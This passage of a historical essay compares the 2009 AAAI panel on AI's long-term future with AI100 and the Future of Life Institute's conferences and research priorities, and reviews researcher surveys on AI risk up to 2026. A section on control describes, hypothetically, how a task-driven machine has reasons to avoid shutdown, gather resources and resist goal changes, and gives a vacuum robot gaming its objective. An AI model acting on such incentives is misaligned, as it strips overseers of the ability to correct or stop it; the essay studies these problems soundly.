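FLI's conferences were broader than the panel but hardly more democratic, since all three events were by invitation. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the 2017 conference for this. They compare it with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, after which biologists largely set the terms on which governments regulated their work. They think FLI repeated the mistake by letting people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, decide which of its risks deserve public debate. They also say that the principles assume superintelligence will arrive, which seems too strong given the wording on capability caution. They put attendance at over 1,000, far above FLI's own list. But even they consider the principles influential and say they set the agenda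 for later statements of AI ethics.

FLI also asked its participants for less intellectual work but a more public commitment. The AAAI panellists had to reach a judgement about the long-term future, which the two chairs then summarised on their behalf. People at FLI's conferences had to sign a few sentences about what the field should do, without having to agree on how likely anything was. Thousands of others could then sign too.

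### What FLI owed to the established field

FLI clearly acknowledged the 2009 panel as a predecessor, rather than a failure to correct. The open letter names the panel as an earlier project with the same motivation. In the attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) call their work "a natural continuation" of the panel and similar efforts. These acknowledgements are not evidence that FLI copied the panel's design. As a new organisation asking AI researchers for their signatures, FLI also had an obvious reason to mention that AAAI had already taken up the subject.

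The shared site is not evidence of influence either. FLI described the 2017 conference as a sequel to Puerto Rico, and in its accounts of the event it does not explain why it chose Asilomar or mention that the panel met there in 2009.

A better reply from those who trace AI safety back to the panel is that FLI could not have done this alone. Its letter had value only if respected AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave their agreement as his reason for donating. Several of those researchers had already discussed the same questions in 2009. Horvitz and Selman sat on the organising committees of both conferences, where FLI identified each as a co-chair of the AAAI panel, presumably because it expected the title to add credibility.

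The panel's call for research also depended on FLI, which more than five years later held the first open competition to pay mainstream academics for such work.

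## What carried over from the panel: people, research questions and opinions

If the AAAI panel shaped later work on AI safety, it should have left some trace in who did that work, the questions they studied, or what AI researchers came to believe. Anyone who traces the field back through AI100 would expect the same people and questions to recur, while anyone who dates it from FLI's conferences would expect newcomers, new questions and a change of opinion around 2015.

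### People

At least fourteen of the panel's 25 members later worked on AI100 or went to FLI's Puerto Rico conference.

| Group | Size | Former panellists |
|---|---|---|
| AI100's first Standing Committee | 7 | Barbara Grosz, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell |
| AI100 Study Panel, 2016 report | 17 | Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone, Milind Tambe |
| AI100 Study Panel, 2021 report | 17 | Craig Boutilier |
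| Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | 77 listed | Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes, Bart Selman |

The fourteenth is Sheila McIlraith, who later joined the Standing Committee. The table compares AAAI's list of panellists with slides that Horvitz made in 2016 and with the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of short biographies from the Puerto Rico conference. The booklet leaves out Horvitz, although he was on the organising committee. Boutilier's name comes from the references in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a set of priorities for AI that Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone wrote with Vincent Conitzer.

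Former panellists therefore held a majority on AI100's first committee, whereas they made up about one in fifteen of the people at Puerto Rico. This supports the view that AI100 continued the panel's work. Horvitz's slides list "value in repeating exercise" among the panel's findings, though the 2009 interim report does not recommend this.

But shared members are weak evidence of influence. Horvitz had chosen leading AI researchers in 2008, and anyone looking for them six years later would have chosen many of the same people. Mitchell had been president of AAAI, and Dietterich was its president when he went to Puerto Rico. Both would have been natural guests at a conference on the future of AI even if the panel had never met.

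Of the six panellists missing from the caption to AAAI's photograph of the 2009 Asilomar meeting, five (Etzioni, Grosz, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone) later worked on AI100. Only six of the nineteen in the photograph did. If the meeting had drawn people into AI100, one would expect the opposite pattern, though the numbers are tiny and the absentees could still have joined the months of discussion by email and telephone. The Puerto Rico list does show the opposite pattern, since all five former panellists on it are in the Asilomar photograph.

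AI100 also recruited from outside the panel's circle. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo had not been panellists, but both attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference and then served on AI100's 2016 Study Panel. FLI and AI100 were drawing on the same small group of people.

A comparison group would help to show whether membership of the panel mattered. One could list researchers who were as eminent in 2008 as the panellists but whom Horvitz did not invite, and count how many later joined AI100 or went to FLI's conferences. If the share was about the same as among the panellists, membership made little difference. Invitations and letters from 2014 would be better evidence, because they might show why the organisers chose people.

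### Research questions

The panel's questions are best found in the research priorities document attached to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. In it, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark give examples of the work that the letter's signatories wanted. They cite the panel three times, and the interim report is the first entry in their bibliography. They also mention AI100 as one of several projects on professional ethics, and quote Horvitz's founding memo on the loss of control.

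All five of the panel's main technical and legal questions reappear, though some of them changed a good deal on the way.

The panellists wanted better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, but Horvitz and Selman gave the subject one sentence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that a proof about an AI system would take the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". As with the tools in Horvitz's memo, the proof is of little use if φ is false in the real world or ψ is a poor description of what people want. Their example of a poor ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. They discuss such failures under "validity", which the interim report does not discuss.

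Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also connected verification to the intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine, before replacing itself with an improved version that reasons by the same rules, tries to prove that the new version's reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot prove this in the obvious way. They did not know whether there was a way around the problem.

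**Control.** The 2015 document repeats the panel's request for smooth transitions between machine and human control, with self-driving cars as the test case. Its long-term section raises the harder problem that a machine choosing whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task if it is off. It has similar reasons to gather resources and resist changes to its goals. The document suggests looking for goals or decision procedures that would make a system "corrigible", the term researchers use for one without these tendencies. The interim report does not discuss this way of losing control.

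On security, both documents recommend research on detecting intrusions and on attacks that use AI. The later one also covers the threat from the AI system itself, and proposes "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet guarantee.

**Liability** is the closest match of the five. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give a concrete example of the panel's question about unforeseen harm. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

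**Intelligence explosion.** The document quotes the interim report's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but an ellipsis between the two omits the words that extend the scepticism to large-scale loss of control. The quotation appears in a section about keeping control of AI systems, so the omitted words were the most relevant part of the panel's verdict. A reader who knew the panel only from this document would think it was more sympathetic to the 2015 agenda than it was.

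Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also reasoned differently about small probabilities. The panel's subgroup on long-term questions had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In their 2015 document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. As a warning against confidence, they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is sound for small sums, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. Rutherford is also a hand-picked case, since many predictions about AI have overestimated progress.

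Much of the new material came from outside the panel. The bibliography includes at least six technical reports from MIRI, as well as work by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro on why machines with very different goals might seek the same things. Some of the older material predates the panel, so it may not have come from there either. In 1994 Dan Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2006 Diana Spears, another panellist, published work on assuring the behaviour of adaptive agents. One of the document's main suggestions for teaching machines human values is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out people's preferences by watching them act. The panellist Andrew Ng had written an early paper on it with Russell in 2000.

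The panel and the FLI document may resemble each other because both drew on research that some panellists had been doing for years. Early drafts could show whether the panel had any further influence. The document's acknowledgements thank Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman for feedback. If the shared questions were added after those four panellists commented, they probably suggested them. The panel may have supplied little more than a respectable precedent if the questions were there from the start.

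### Opinions around 2015

Selman recalled little urgency on the 2009 panel, but in his Puerto Rico talk he reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" since then, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had built methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that the machine would already have information about its surroundings, but no system could reliably provide it. He gave the example of Stanley, the 2005 robot car from panellist Sebastian Thrun's team, which he said "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could recognise images and speech, they could apply these older methods to the real world, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer". He admitted that the field had not foreseen the progress in perception. The central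 ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more data and computing power, and many researchers had given up on them.

This explanation fits neither history of AI safety well. Selman credits technical progress for the change and mentions the panel only as a record of how people used to think. FLI could not have caused the change either, because he was already describing it at FLI's first conference. But this is one well-placed person's impression, and he gives no figure for the "good fraction".

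Selman did not think the new mood had produced a plan. He suggested that researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict face recognition or the other technologies such drones would use. He put more hope in safeguards within AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules that monitor a system while it runs.

Two other panellists, Dietterich and Horvitz, had changed their views less. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, they compared the dangers of failing to instruct a machine correctly to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles an hour and run people over. Dietterich and Horvitz put out-of-control superintelligence in the same class of dangers.

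The two developed this that October in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), a response to the "several luminaries" who had spoken of AI as a threat to humanity. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating the loss of control over AI, even if they judged the risk very small and distant. But they gave more weight to nearer problems, including software bugs, cyberattacks and how people and machines share control. Their position was close to what the panel had concluded six years earlier, but they were more willing to treat the long-term danger as a research subject, and they dropped the idea that experts should explain to the public why they feel comfortable.

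Other panellists were openly dismissive. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that most experts agreed with him. In 2016 he asked 193 AAAI Fellows, distinguished researchers honoured by the society, when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. In MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

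Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that the poll had asked about timing, not danger. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and a person could expect it in forty years and still be worried now. They were right, and Etzioni's own figures are less comforting than his summary, since three-quarters of respondents thought that superintelligence would come eventually. Their view was less dismissive than the AI100 report that Etzioni helped to write, which came out the same month as his summary.

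### Where researchers stand now

In March 2025 AAAI published the results of another presidential panel, on the future of AI research, led by Francesca Rossi, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Unlike Horvitz's 2009 panel, Rossi's ran a survey, which 475 people answered, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About 70% opposed halting research on it until people could fully control it.

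The first result resembles the scepticism of 2009, but it concerns only scaling, and a researcher who doubts that scaling would be enough might still expect some other approach to succeed. Insiders have also got this kind of judgement wrong before, as AI100 now admits about the transformer. The second result shows that most respondents rejected a halt, but not how many would have accepted something milder. People who choose to answer a survey from a scientific society may not be typical of the field, which now includes many company engineers who have little to do with AAAI.

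Larger surveys give seemingly contradictory results. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

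A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Most of the worries they named were not existential, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% supported it.

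The two surveys are compatible. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is very high by the standards of any other technology, and still name disinformation as the biggest worry because it is already here. Dietterich is right that a question can plant an idea. But answers to an open question about the *greatest* worry leave out every smaller one, so they cannot show that researchers consider existential risk negligible.

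*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They disagreed about whether machines that do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, and when. The interviewees either worked at leading AI companies or had published on self-improving systems at a top venue, so the sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously enough to study it. Even so, the subject has become respectable enough that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most prestigious meetings, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. Some of the 2009 panellists had asked for this kind of work.

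In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They see "a real risk" that automated AI research will make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the work if necessary. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their warning combines the two possibilities that the AAAI panel doubted, an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Because the statement is a petition, it does not show how many of the signatories' colleagues did not agree.

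By November 2026, a survey of AI researchers had found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). AAAI's survey the year before had asked a different question, so this may not be a reversal of its result. AAAI asked about a complete halt, which someone who wants slower development could easily have opposed. The newer survey's combined figure also does not show how many researchers would stop development rather than slow it.

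None of these surveys repeats a question from 2009, because no vote by the panel was ever published. To measure how far opinion has moved, AAAI could ask its Fellows and the former panellists how likely they now consider an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Asking any panellists who changed their minds why they did so would also show whether they credit the panel, FLI or, as Selman does, advances in AI.
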